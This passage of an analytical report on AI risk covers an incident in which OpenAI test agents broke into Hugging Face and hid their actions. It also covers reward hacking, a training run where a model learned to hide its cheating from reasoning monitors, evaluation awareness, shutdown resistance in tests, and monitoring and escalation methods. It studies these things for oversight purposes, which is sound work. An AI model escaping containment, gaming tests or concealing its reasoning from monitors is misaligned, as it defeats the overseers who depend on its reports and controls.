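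Even a hundredfold improvement may not be enough at this scale. If one test run in 100 leads to an attempted break-out, and better safeguards cut this to one in 10,000, a laboratory doing 140,000 runs would still expect about 14 attempts. At Hugging Face, one agent's discovery soon spread to hundreds of agents.

The two readings are compatible. OpenAI was careless, and its agents did things that a careless company's software could not have done a few years earlier. The readings differ mainly on whether competent security would be enough for the next generation of models. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in Fortune (2026) that the best scientists still don't know how to prevent this kind of behaviour. If she is right, good security delays the problem but doesn't solve it.

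### Where each reading would send the money

Klonick wants mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how laboratories contain their models, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to outsiders. A funder who agrees would pay for auditors, security engineers and lawyers. Other industries already have people who do similar work, so this money could be useful fairly soon. Klonick also warns that a kill switch addresses the wrong problem and could be hard to replace once it is law.

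Someone persuaded by Cotra would put more resources into finding out why the agents behaved as they did. After the break-in, METR called for independent investigations of what had "motivated" misbehaving agents and how training had produced those motives (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). This work needs scarce researchers and access to unreleased models. Cotra's reading also supports searching for agents running without permission, and slowing development if the research falls behind.

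A third group would spend on defence. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, calls attempts at control futile, partly because regulation would have to be global. CEPA, a think tank, points out that when Hugging Face tried to use a commercial AI model against the intruders, the model's safety restrictions interfered, so the company switched to an open Chinese model. But better defences at hospitals and power companies would do little against agents hidden inside an AI laboratory.

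Spending on monitoring internal tests makes sense on any of these views, because it would catch a badly configured server as well as a scheming AI agent, and it produces records that investigators can use. The views conflict most over pauses and shutdown powers, which seem essential if developers are losing control of their AI systems but excessive if OpenAI only needed better security.

### How well the warning worked

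A warning shot can help prevent a catastrophe only if it reveals the danger, comes early enough, and is recognised and met with a fitting response. The July break-in fell short of a catastrophe and exposed behaviour that earlier public cases had only suggested. Whether it came early enough depends on which forecast is right. If AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, governments have months to act. On Erdil's estimate of 2040 for full automation, they have more than a decade.

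People outside OpenAI recognised the problem quickly, but the company was slow to do so. Staff saw warning signs about six weeks before the break-in. After the July crash, the company opened a security investigation, closed a known weakness and removed exposed credentials, but it missed the wider significance of the agents' messages and internet access. The agents would have been easiest to stop at that point. OpenAI accepted the term "warning shot" within weeks of the story becoming public, which is more than many sceptics expected of an AI company.

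Public concern is also high. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. A September Quinnipiac poll found 73% at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Neither figure shows that the incidents changed anyone's mind, because that would require asking similar people the same question before and after July.

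Although OpenAI changed a great deal, the overall response to the incidents has been weak so far. The federal practices are voluntary, the bills haven't passed, and the lawsuit may take years. In October, Dempsey surveyed the lawsuits, investigations and task forces and concluded that "a lot of this may be churn", although some of it could have real force.

Some of the activity would also have happened without the break-in.

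| Response | How far the incidents caused it |
|---|---|
| US export controls on Anthropic's models | Not at all, since the government imposed them in June |
| OpenAI's August safeguards | Partly. OpenAI also had early evidence that its Astra model was dangerously good at hacking |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably the timing more than the content, since it appeared one day after OpenAI's admission |
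| Federal practices on control incidents | Probably a lot, since they address this kind of event directly, though researchers had been asking for near-miss reports for years |
| California's lawsuit | Almost entirely, since the complaint centres on Hugging Face |
| US–China talks and the Manchester Compact | Unclear, since leaders had other reasons to discuss control of AI |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which requires stronger safeguards under rules OpenAI had written earlier. An ordinary capability test would therefore have led to some of the new monitoring even without the Hugging Face incident, so not all of it can be attributed to that warning shot.

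One year is too short to tell whether the response will last. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months, and a company can drop a voluntary safeguard with much less notice. The response is also a poor guide to how people would react to other kinds of warning. These incidents left computer records, and OpenAI admitted responsibility within days, but after an AI-assisted disease outbreak, investigators might have neither such records nor a quick admission.

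A drop in reported incidents in 2027 would also be hard to interpret. It could happen because companies had gained control of their agents, because fear of lawsuits had made companies search less thoroughly, or because the agents had become better at avoiding detection.

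## What leading indicators can say about rare failures

Small AI failures are common enough to count. If their number reliably rose before a large failure, funders could watch the count and move money when it went up, rather than argue about forecasts. Engineers in dangerous industries have tracked small failures this way for almost a century, with mixed results.

### Injury rates and refinery explosions

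In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for a US insurance company, estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. People usually draw these figures as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. Many safety managers concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would make the serious ones rarer too.

Preventing minor accidents also prevents serious ones when both have the same cause. A worker who trips over a loose cable may get a bruise or fall down a flight of stairs, so taping down the cable prevents both. But many disasters have different causes from everyday accidents.

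In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) found that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge the risk of fires and explosions at its US refineries. Improving injury rates gave BP false confidence. These rates mostly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which tend to hurt one worker at a time, while explosions come from problems such as corrosion, excess pressure and faulty alarms.

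Suppose a refinery has 100 injuries a year, 95 from slips and vehicles and five from leaks. Better boots and lower speed limits cut slip and vehicle injuries to 40, while neglected pipes double leak injuries to ten. Total injuries have halved, but an explosion has become more likely.

BP also tracked several measures relevant to explosions, but apparently didn't understand or accept what they implied. Managers combined the figures as they passed them up the company, so senior executives no longer saw separate results for each refinery. The panel also thought staff were probably underreporting near misses.

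The panel did not investigate what caused the explosion, so its report can't show that better indicators would have prevented it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which did investigate, blamed organizational and safety failings at all levels of BP and also called for new indicators. For a refinery, these might include the number of overdue pipe inspections or the share of emergency alarms that fail a test. Both are useful because a corroded pipe or a broken alarm can contribute to an explosion.

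### Whether small AI failures share causes with large ones

The best evidence that small AI failures can be informative concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing what its developers wanted. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes 8,993 artificial tasks in which a model could cheat, some where cheating would do minor harm and others where it would do serious harm. After researchers trained a model to cheat on the low-harm tasks, it also cheated much more than before on the high-harm ones, so the two kinds of cheating had at least one cause in common.

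The experiment doesn't show that the relationship also works in reverse. A developer who trained a model to stop cheating on minor tasks might make it more honest in general, or might only teach it which tasks people check.

*Why do models task game* compares many existing models. Those that cheated more when acting as agents also tended to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. Models may have a general tendency to bluff, which would make invented answers an easily measured indicator of worse behaviour. But the researchers note that developers' priorities could explain the correlation instead. If so, a company that fixed only the invented answers would improve the indicator without reducing the cheating.

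In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good news about higher-stakes settings to the extent that failures there have the same causes as the cheating.

Counts of AI incidents are a much cruder indicator, because they group together failures that have many different causes. They also tend to rise as more people use AI. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) cites OECD data in which incidents and hazards rose from about 20 a month in 2018 to more than 500 by late 2023. AI use grew enormously over that period, so the rate of failure per use could have fallen.

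A regulator can also distort its own data. Cebrian and colleagues simulated an agency that receives more reports than it can handle. When the agency dealt with the most serious reports first, it reduced severe harms more effectively but tended to neglect problems that ordinary users reported. If those users give up reporting, the agency will see fewer such problems and may conclude they have become rarer.

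### What a clean test record rules out

The rarest failures may produce no small events to count, which leaves testers with only a record of tests in which nothing went wrong. A simple formula gives the limit of what that record can rule out.

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each use, independently of the others. Its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we look for the *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

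(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is very close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But 3,000 tests have only a 0.3% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in a million uses, and a model with a billion uses would produce about 1,000 such failures. A company can apologise for rude answers, but 3,000 clean tests give little reassurance if a single failure could start an epidemic.

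The formula also holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a laboratory runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, it gets 3,000 results from only 30 situations. Even if the model passes every time, it could fail in up to about 10% of the situations it will meet. The bound is even less reliable if the model recognises the tests and behaves differently in them.

Other industries face the same problem. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US aviation rules, which require less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, equivalent to one aircraft flying non-stop for about 340,000 years.

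Aircraft engineers estimate the rate of rare crashes by testing the parts and calculating how they could fail together. If a crash requires three systems to fail in the same hour, and each fails independently in one hour out of 1,000, the combined rate is one in a billion. Engineers can check each system's rate in a few thousand hours. But if all three systems share a power supply that fails once in 100,000 hours, a crash is about 10,000 times as likely as calculated. An AI company that uses three copies of one model to monitor its agents could also assume that failures are independent, even though the copies may all overlook the same thing.

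### Extrapolating from the worst results

A test that records only "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't show how likely the model was to give a dangerous answer. Two questions may both get a safe answer, even though the model would answer one dangerously once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures that have not yet appeared.

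Researchers first estimate the probability that each test query will produce the dangerous behaviour. They can do this by asking the model the same question many times, or by calculating how likely it is to write a particular dangerous sentence. The second method can measure probabilities far too small to observe by repetition.

Next, they convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, implies that the highest values from many different distributions follow similar patterns. In the pattern that Jones and colleagues assume, the scores lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. If one query in *n* scores above *Q*, then for large *n*

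log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*

The researchers estimate *a* and *b* from the test results, then extend the line to the much larger number of queries the model will receive after release.

The following invented figures lie on such a line. A developer with 1,000 test queries could measure the first two rows and would have to predict the others.

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest query produces a dangerous answer |
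|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

In this example, the developer would probably see no dangerous answers in testing, yet could predict that some users would find a question that gets a dangerous answer one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, with up to 100,000 AI-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

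They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere, varying the standing instructions that a business might give the model. The predicted probabilities were off by five percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instruction had yet made the model more likely than not to choose the bad option. A model may also act differently as an agent than its multiple-choice answers suggest.

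The forecasts assume that the line stays straight beyond the observed data. A hydrologist with a century of river levels can estimate the size of a thousand-year flood, but the estimate will be wrong if water at a height never recorded before bursts a dam upstream. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 in their experiments, whereas a popular model receives billions of queries. They expect the method to work for billions of queries but haven't tested it on that many.

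They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Real attackers change their questions when the first ones fail, and users find new uses for a model. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had intended its agents to work alone. Forecasts based on thousands of isolated agents would have left out what hundreds could do once they shared discoveries.

One remedy is to keep updating the forecast after release. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers track the riskiest query so far and estimate how much longer they can run the model before a failure becomes likely. This would make the method a true leading indicator, based on real queries instead of the developer's guesses about them.

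### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Extreme-value methods estimate how an AI model will behave, but assessing the accumulative risk that Kasirzadeh describes requires estimating how close a society or an institution is to collapse. Ecologists and climate scientists have a possible indicator for this called critical slowing down, which Marten Scheffer and colleagues described in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009).

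Many systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point, while their average condition still looks normal. They behave like a ball in a bowl that gradually becomes shallower. The ball takes longer to roll back to the bottom after a push, and eventually a small push sends it over the edge.

Suppose a hospital's waiting times rise whenever its AI scheduling system fails. At first, staff clear half of the backlog each day. As the hospital loses people who can schedule by hand, they clear only a tenth each day, and a backlog takes almost a week to halve. If a fraction *r* of the backlog remains each day, and the daily shocks have variance *s*², the variance of the backlog is

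*s*² / (1 − *r*²)

When *r* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance increases from about 1.3*s*² to 5.3*s*². Waiting times therefore vary more, and each day's figure is closer to the previous day's, even though the shocks are no bigger. A health regulator could look for both signs without knowing exactly where the tipping point is.

The method misses some collapses. It needs a long series of measurements, which may not exist for an industry that adopts AI within a year. A very large shock, such as the blackouts in Kasirzadeh's story of 2040, can also cause a system to collapse even if it has been recovering well from small ones. And a treacherous turn would give no such sign, because the AI system would be choosing when to act rather than losing stability.

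It also produces false alarms. A hospital may recover more slowly because of staff holidays, or it may be getting steadily worse with no tipping point ahead. Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 hospitals, ten of which are close to collapse. If the method detects eight of the ten but wrongly flags 10% of the others, the regulator gets 107 alarms, of which eight are real. Such alarms could still be worthwhile if the regulator responds by inspecting the hospitals, but not if it responds by closing them.

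Studies of past collapses can make leading indicators look more reliable than they are. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and picked out those that had collapsed by chance. These often showed the supposed warning signs too. Researchers who study only collapses can't tell how often the same signs appear without one.

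### When developers train against an indicator

An indicator can also stop working because people try to improve it. BP typically based 30% of refinery employees' variable pay on safety performance, according to Baker and colleagues. Paying people for a good safety record gives them a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason not to report them.

Training an AI model can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. The written reasoning gives developers evidence they can't get from the answer alone, though it is incomplete, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned.

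In October 2026 Google published results from a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by words associated with cheating, fell by 61%, but features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

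Suppose the model cheated 1,000 times at the start and the 26% increase is a fair measure of how much more it cheated by the end.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats the model mentioned | 888 | 801 |
| Cheats it didn't mention | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

A developer who counted suspicious words in the model's reasoning would have seen them fall by 61% while cheating rose by about a quarter. The model could reduce the penalty by cheating less or by writing about it less, and the second was apparently easier to learn. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in suspicious words.

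This was one small run that was not part of any model Google released, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. At the end, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its cheats, so its reasoning was still worth reading.

Keeping an indicator out of training, for example by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, may not be enough to keep it reliable. Suppose a laboratory trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one whose reasoning mentions cheating least. It hasn't penalised any version for what it wrote, but it may have picked the version that reveals the least about its cheating rather than the one that cheats least. Developers could reduce this problem by choosing between versions with one set of tests and giving an outside evaluator a different set, which they never use to make changes, because retraining the model every time it failed those tests would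 gradually train it to pass them too.

### Choosing indicators by causal path

A good indicator measures something that would help cause the disaster, so choosing one has to start with an account of how the disaster could happen. Campos and colleagues, who work mostly at the French nonprofit SaferAI, propose a way to do this for advanced AI.

A government or company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then writes out the steps by which a model could cause harm and chooses two kinds of measurement. A *key risk indicator* measures the danger, such as a model's success at a particular hacking task. A *key control indicator* measures the protection, such as the share of dangerous requests that the safeguards block. When the risk indicator crosses a threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching threshold. If it can't, development has to stop.

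Suppose a government will accept about a 1% chance per year that an AI model helps someone to black out a city. Experts expect 100 serious attempts a year, and tests suggest that 10% of them would succeed with the model's full help. The safeguards can then fail in no more than one attempt in 1,000, since

100 × 10% × 1/1,000 = 0.01 blackouts a year

If 50% of attempts would succeed with the next model's help, the safeguards can fail at most once in 5,000 attempts. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer would need 15,000 clean tests to support that claim, up from 3,000 for the first model. The developer therefore needs more evidence of safety as the model gets better at hacking.

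Experts would also choose tests whose scores have practical meaning. Campos and colleagues suggest asking them which hacking task a model would have to master to add ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company. A score on that task would be much easier to interpret than one on a general programming test.

The weak point is that some of the numbers are guesses. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year instead of 100, the risk is almost ten times what the government agreed to accept, even if every indicator is within its limit. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a similar criticism of AI companies' policies on what level of dangerous ability will lead them to add safeguards. Anthropic's first policy defined a catastrophe partly as thousands of deaths directly caused by an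 AI model, without a rigorous argument for that figure. The definition also considers one model at a time, so it leaves out disasters caused by a combination of models that are each safe alone. The word "directly" leaves out disasters to which AI contributes less obviously, for example by setting off an arms race that leads to war.

These problems are far from solved. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the field still lacks a stable scientific consensus, and that most existing standards for managing AI risk were written for narrower systems. Even so, when people write out the steps, they can see exactly which guess they disagree about. It is easier to investigate whether there will be 100 attempts or 1,000 than whether AI is dangerous.

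Intelligence agencies use a method called indications and warning to anticipate attacks. Analysts list in advance what an enemy would have to do before attacking, such as moving fuel to the border or cancelling soldiers' leave, and then watch for those preparations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies the method to AI. It lists seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and defines warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental loss of control.

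Researchers have already seen all seven indicators in some form. An indicator that appears in nearly every model can't separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Suppose 1% of models are dangerous and 90% of those deceive their testers. If 80% of safe models also do, catching a model deceiving its testers raises the chance that it is dangerous from 1% to only 1.1%. If just 5% of safe models do, the chance rises to 15%. Analysts therefore need to know how severe and deliberate the deception was, as well as whether it happened.

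The Hugging Face break-in would also be hard to place on the scale. The agents hid their actions, took resources without permission and caused measurable harm, all of which suggest level 4. But they did so during a test, and level 1 is for behaviour that appears only in research or controlled evaluations. The scale can understate the severity of an escape from a test because its levels are defined as if tests were contained.

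The most useful indicators may be steps an AI system could not avoid. If agents hid inside an AI company and kept running without permission, as Cotra fears, they could delete messages and write innocent-looking reasoning, but they would still need chips. The company could compare the work its chips did with the work staff had authorised, using meters the agents couldn't alter. This would not catch agents that did their own work under cover of an authorised job. The comparison would also have to be very accurate, because explaining 99.9% of the activity on a million chips would still leave the equivalent of 1,000 chips unexplained.

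## How each priority shapes evaluation and monitoring

The two priorities lead to very different tests. Someone who fears a sudden catastrophe wants to know, before a model's release, the worst thing it could do, while someone who fears gradual harm wants to know what ordinary use does to people over months or years.

| | Sudden catastrophe | Gradual harm |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers study | The model, pushed to its limits | People and institutions that use the model normally |
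| When | Mostly before release | For months or years after release |
| What they compare | The model's ability with a threshold | Users with similar non-users |
| What follows a bad result | More safeguards, a delay or a halt | A redesign, a warning or limits on use |
| The most worrying mistake | The model hides or fails to show an ability | Something other than AI causes or masks the effect |

Most leading developers have written the first design into a *frontier safety framework*, a published policy that links tests and safeguards to capability thresholds. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy by December 2025.

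These policies mostly leave out gradual harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, says in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that such policies are most useful for severe, large-scale risks that could be instantaneous or irreversible. There are a few exceptions, such as NVIDIA's policy, which covers large-scale unlawful discrimination.

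### A capability evaluation, step by step

If a company worries that its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, its evaluation starts with a threat path, an account of who might do this and how. According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts may start from a disaster and ask how AI could contribute, or from a model's abilities and ask how someone could misuse them. They consult specialists, run exercises and list the specific tasks a model might help with.

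The company then chooses safe tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic used a public set of biology questions, "uplift trials" that measure how much a model helps novices, and tests of how well the model could automate some of the work of acquiring a pathogen.

In a simple uplift trial, 60 novices might attempt a harmless task with the model's help and another 60 with only a search engine. If 15 succeeded with the model and 6 without it, the model would have raised the success rate from 10% to 25%. But with so few people, the true increase could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 percentage points.

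Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability (elicitation). A model that refuses dangerous requests scores zero even if it knows the answers, so testers may remove the refusals, add better tools and allow many attempts. Many attempts matter because an attacker who can recognise the right answer needs only one success, and a model that solves a task in 5% of attempts has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 60. Seven of the twelve policies that METR reviewed included a commitment to full elicitation. Elicitation can also be dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test with reduced safeguards.

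Next, the company compares the results with its threshold. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes, a model crosses one threshold if it could "significantly help" people with a basic scientific education to make and use such weapons. The policy gives no number, so somebody has to judge whether a rise from 10% to 25% is significant.

The result also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's policy compared a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Meta's test was whether a model made anything possible that existing tools and other models did not. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a moving baseline allows "risk creep". A test meant to prevent sudden catastrophe can then miss a danger that grows gradually. Suppose each new model makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the last, and the company accepts any increase below 15%. Ten models in a row would pass, but the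 attack would end up 2.6 times as likely to succeed as it was before the first.

If a model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters and better protection against theft, and checks whether they are enough. Nine of the twelve policies provided for holding back a release if the safeguards fell short, and eight for halting development. But in mid-2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to reconsider their safeguards if a competitor went ahead without comparable ones, while promising to remain more cautious than that competitor.

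### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change its behavior. Drivers slow down when they see a speed camera, so the camera's records understate their usual speed.

When the UK's AI Security Institute replayed its July 2026 incident, newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the lower attack rate hard to interpret. Suppose a model attacks in 30% of runs when it takes the situation to be real and in 5% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 20% of runs, testers will see attacks in 25% of all runs. If a new version suspects a test in 80% of runs, that figure will fall to 10%. The new version would look much safer in testing but would be just as dangerous in the real world.

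Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse, because a model that thinks its target is imaginary may attack more freely. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real did not reduce its attacks, but the model may not have believed this.

Models' written reasoning is incomplete, so a model may suspect it is being tested without saying so. Testers therefore can't solve the problem by looking only at runs in which the model doesn't mention a test. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead both testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem.

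Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, weakens pre-release tests the most. Companies rely on low scores on tests for dangerous abilities when they decide that a model is safe to release, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety if the model can hide what it can do. A high score is still good evidence of danger, because a model can't demonstrate an ability it lacks.

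Studies of ordinary users are less vulnerable to this problem because the conversations are real and researchers measure the effects on people. Records of ordinary use can also show that tests are unrealistic. If a model invents answers in 3% of real conversations but only 0.3% of test conversations, its developer should distrust the tests.

### A long-term study of users

Suppose a health agency wants to know whether AI companions harm their users' mental health. It would first choose which outcomes to measure, such as new diagnoses of psychosis and scores on a loneliness questionnaire. Time spent with the companion would be easier to track, but heavy use isn't necessarily harmful.

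The agency would also need a baseline. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Some people in any large population have these problems, so the figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. To estimate that, the agency would have to compare users with similar people who don't use the product.

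Rare outcomes require very large studies. A trial would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in an outcome's rate from 0.07% to 0.14%, at the usual 5% significance level. With 10,000 in each group, researchers would expect about seven cases in one and 14 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Suppose 5% of users are vulnerable and lose ten points on a wellbeing scale, while everyone else gains half a point. The average would fall by only 0.025 points, so the agency should study vulnerable people separately. It should name the groups in advance, because if researchers check 20 separate groups for a product that has no effect on anyone, they have about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result.

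The hardest step is to show that the companion caused the harm. The agency could offer free subscriptions to a random half of its volunteers. Suppose the offer raises the share who use a companion from 40% to 60%, and the average loneliness score in that half ends up one point higher than in the other half. If the offer affects loneliness only by getting more people to use a companion, the whole difference comes from the 20% who use one because of the offer, so their scores must have risen by about five points on average.

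To measure effects on institutions, researchers could randomly choose which hospitals get an AI scheduling system this year and which get it next year. At the end of the first year, both groups could work for a day without it. Comparing them would show whether staff had lost skills they might need in an emergency.

The results may arrive too late to affect the model in the study. If recruitment takes three months, follow-up a year and analysis another three months, the agency will publish after 18 months. If the company released a new model every two and a half months, the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, seven would have come out by then, and it might have retired the model in the study.

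The study would still be useful if later models shared the feature that caused the harm, such as a tendency to flatter users. Researchers could also recruit a new group every few months and publish early results. But a company could always claim that its latest model had fixed the problem, and for a while nobody would have the data to show otherwise.

### Persuasion tested both ways

Persuasion by AI assistants could do sudden or gradual harm. A government might use an assistant to swing an election in two weeks, or millions of people might slowly adopt an assistant's opinions without anyone intending it. Of the twelve policies METR reviewed, only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's listed manipulation or persuasion among their main threats. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice does include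 harmful manipulation.

To test for the worst case, a company could instruct its model to be as persuasive as possible. In a test that might take a week, a thousand volunteers could discuss a political claim with the model and another thousand could discuss it with a professional campaigner. If the model changed many more minds than the campaigner, the company could add safeguards before release.

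With groups of this size, however, the company could reliably detect only differences of about six percentage points or more. Suppose an ordinary assistant, with no instruction to persuade, makes its users 0.2 percentage points more likely each week to accept one side's view. The test would miss this effect, but if the weekly effects lasted and added up, they would total about ten points after a year.

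A year-long study of a model's users and non-users could detect a change of ten points. But it would probably miss a government's use of the same model to target 50,000 voters just before an election. Few of those voters would be in the study, and the results would come out after the vote.

Both designs could miss a third kind of manipulation. Gomez and colleagues describe how the Pravda network, more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence, spread disinformation so that AI developers would train models on it. An audit by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. Nobody had told the chatbots to persuade anyone, so a test of their persuasive ability would not have found the problem. A study of users might have detected changed opinions but not their source.

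An audit like NewsGuard's is much quicker than a long-term study, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users saw the false claims or whether they believed them.

### Databases, near misses and alarms

Tests cannot cover everything people will do with a model, so both priorities also need monitoring after release. The main monitoring tools differ in how well they suit each priority.

| Tool | For sudden catastrophe | For gradual harm |
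|---|---|---|
| Incident database | Helps people learn from smaller failures, but records a catastrophe too late | Can reveal repeated problems, but misses harm without a clear event |
| Near-miss reports | Can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt | Little use when there is no single event to report |
| Escalation triggers | Can bring in outside help quickly | Work only if they respond to totals or trends |
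| Emergency halt | Can limit the damage if somebody acts in time | Seldom suitable, because many people may rely on the product |

The AI Incident Database includes alleged and confirmed harms, which people submit and editors review. The OECD's monitor collects incidents and hazards automatically from the news. Both therefore record dramatic failures better than slow changes that no journalist has noticed. Developers can't always supply the missing information either. Matias and Zhang point out that the maker of a downloadable model can't see what happens when others run it, so they want reports from everyone in the AI supply chain.

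Near-miss reports are common in other industries. Aviation investigators examine near misses without assigning blame, and banking rules use them to assess risk. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that required near-miss reports.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a way to define reportable incidents. Before releasing a model, a company would write down its argument that the model doesn't threaten national security. It would then have to report any event that weakened the argument within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, if the company had claimed that its model could not help a non-expert exploit software flaws, it would have to report a non-expert who used it to do so, even if nobody was harmed.

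This would produce much earlier warnings than a rule triggered only by deaths. But a company that made vague claims would have less to report, so a regulator would have to check the claims first. Ortega's proposal also covers only models that are already public, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

An escalation criterion tells officials when a report needs wider attention. Gomez and colleagues, writing in April 2026, developed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten real or alleged incidents. An assessor asks, in this order:

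1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is this kind of incident outside the rules, as military uses often are?
3. Does it need immediate escalation, for example because a developer has lost control of a model?
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that they should count together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
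7. Could irreversible damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a wider weakness?

In the table, "escalate" means that countries should coordinate a response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
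| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Chatbot users showed signs of severe mental distress | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| The Pravda network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
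| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

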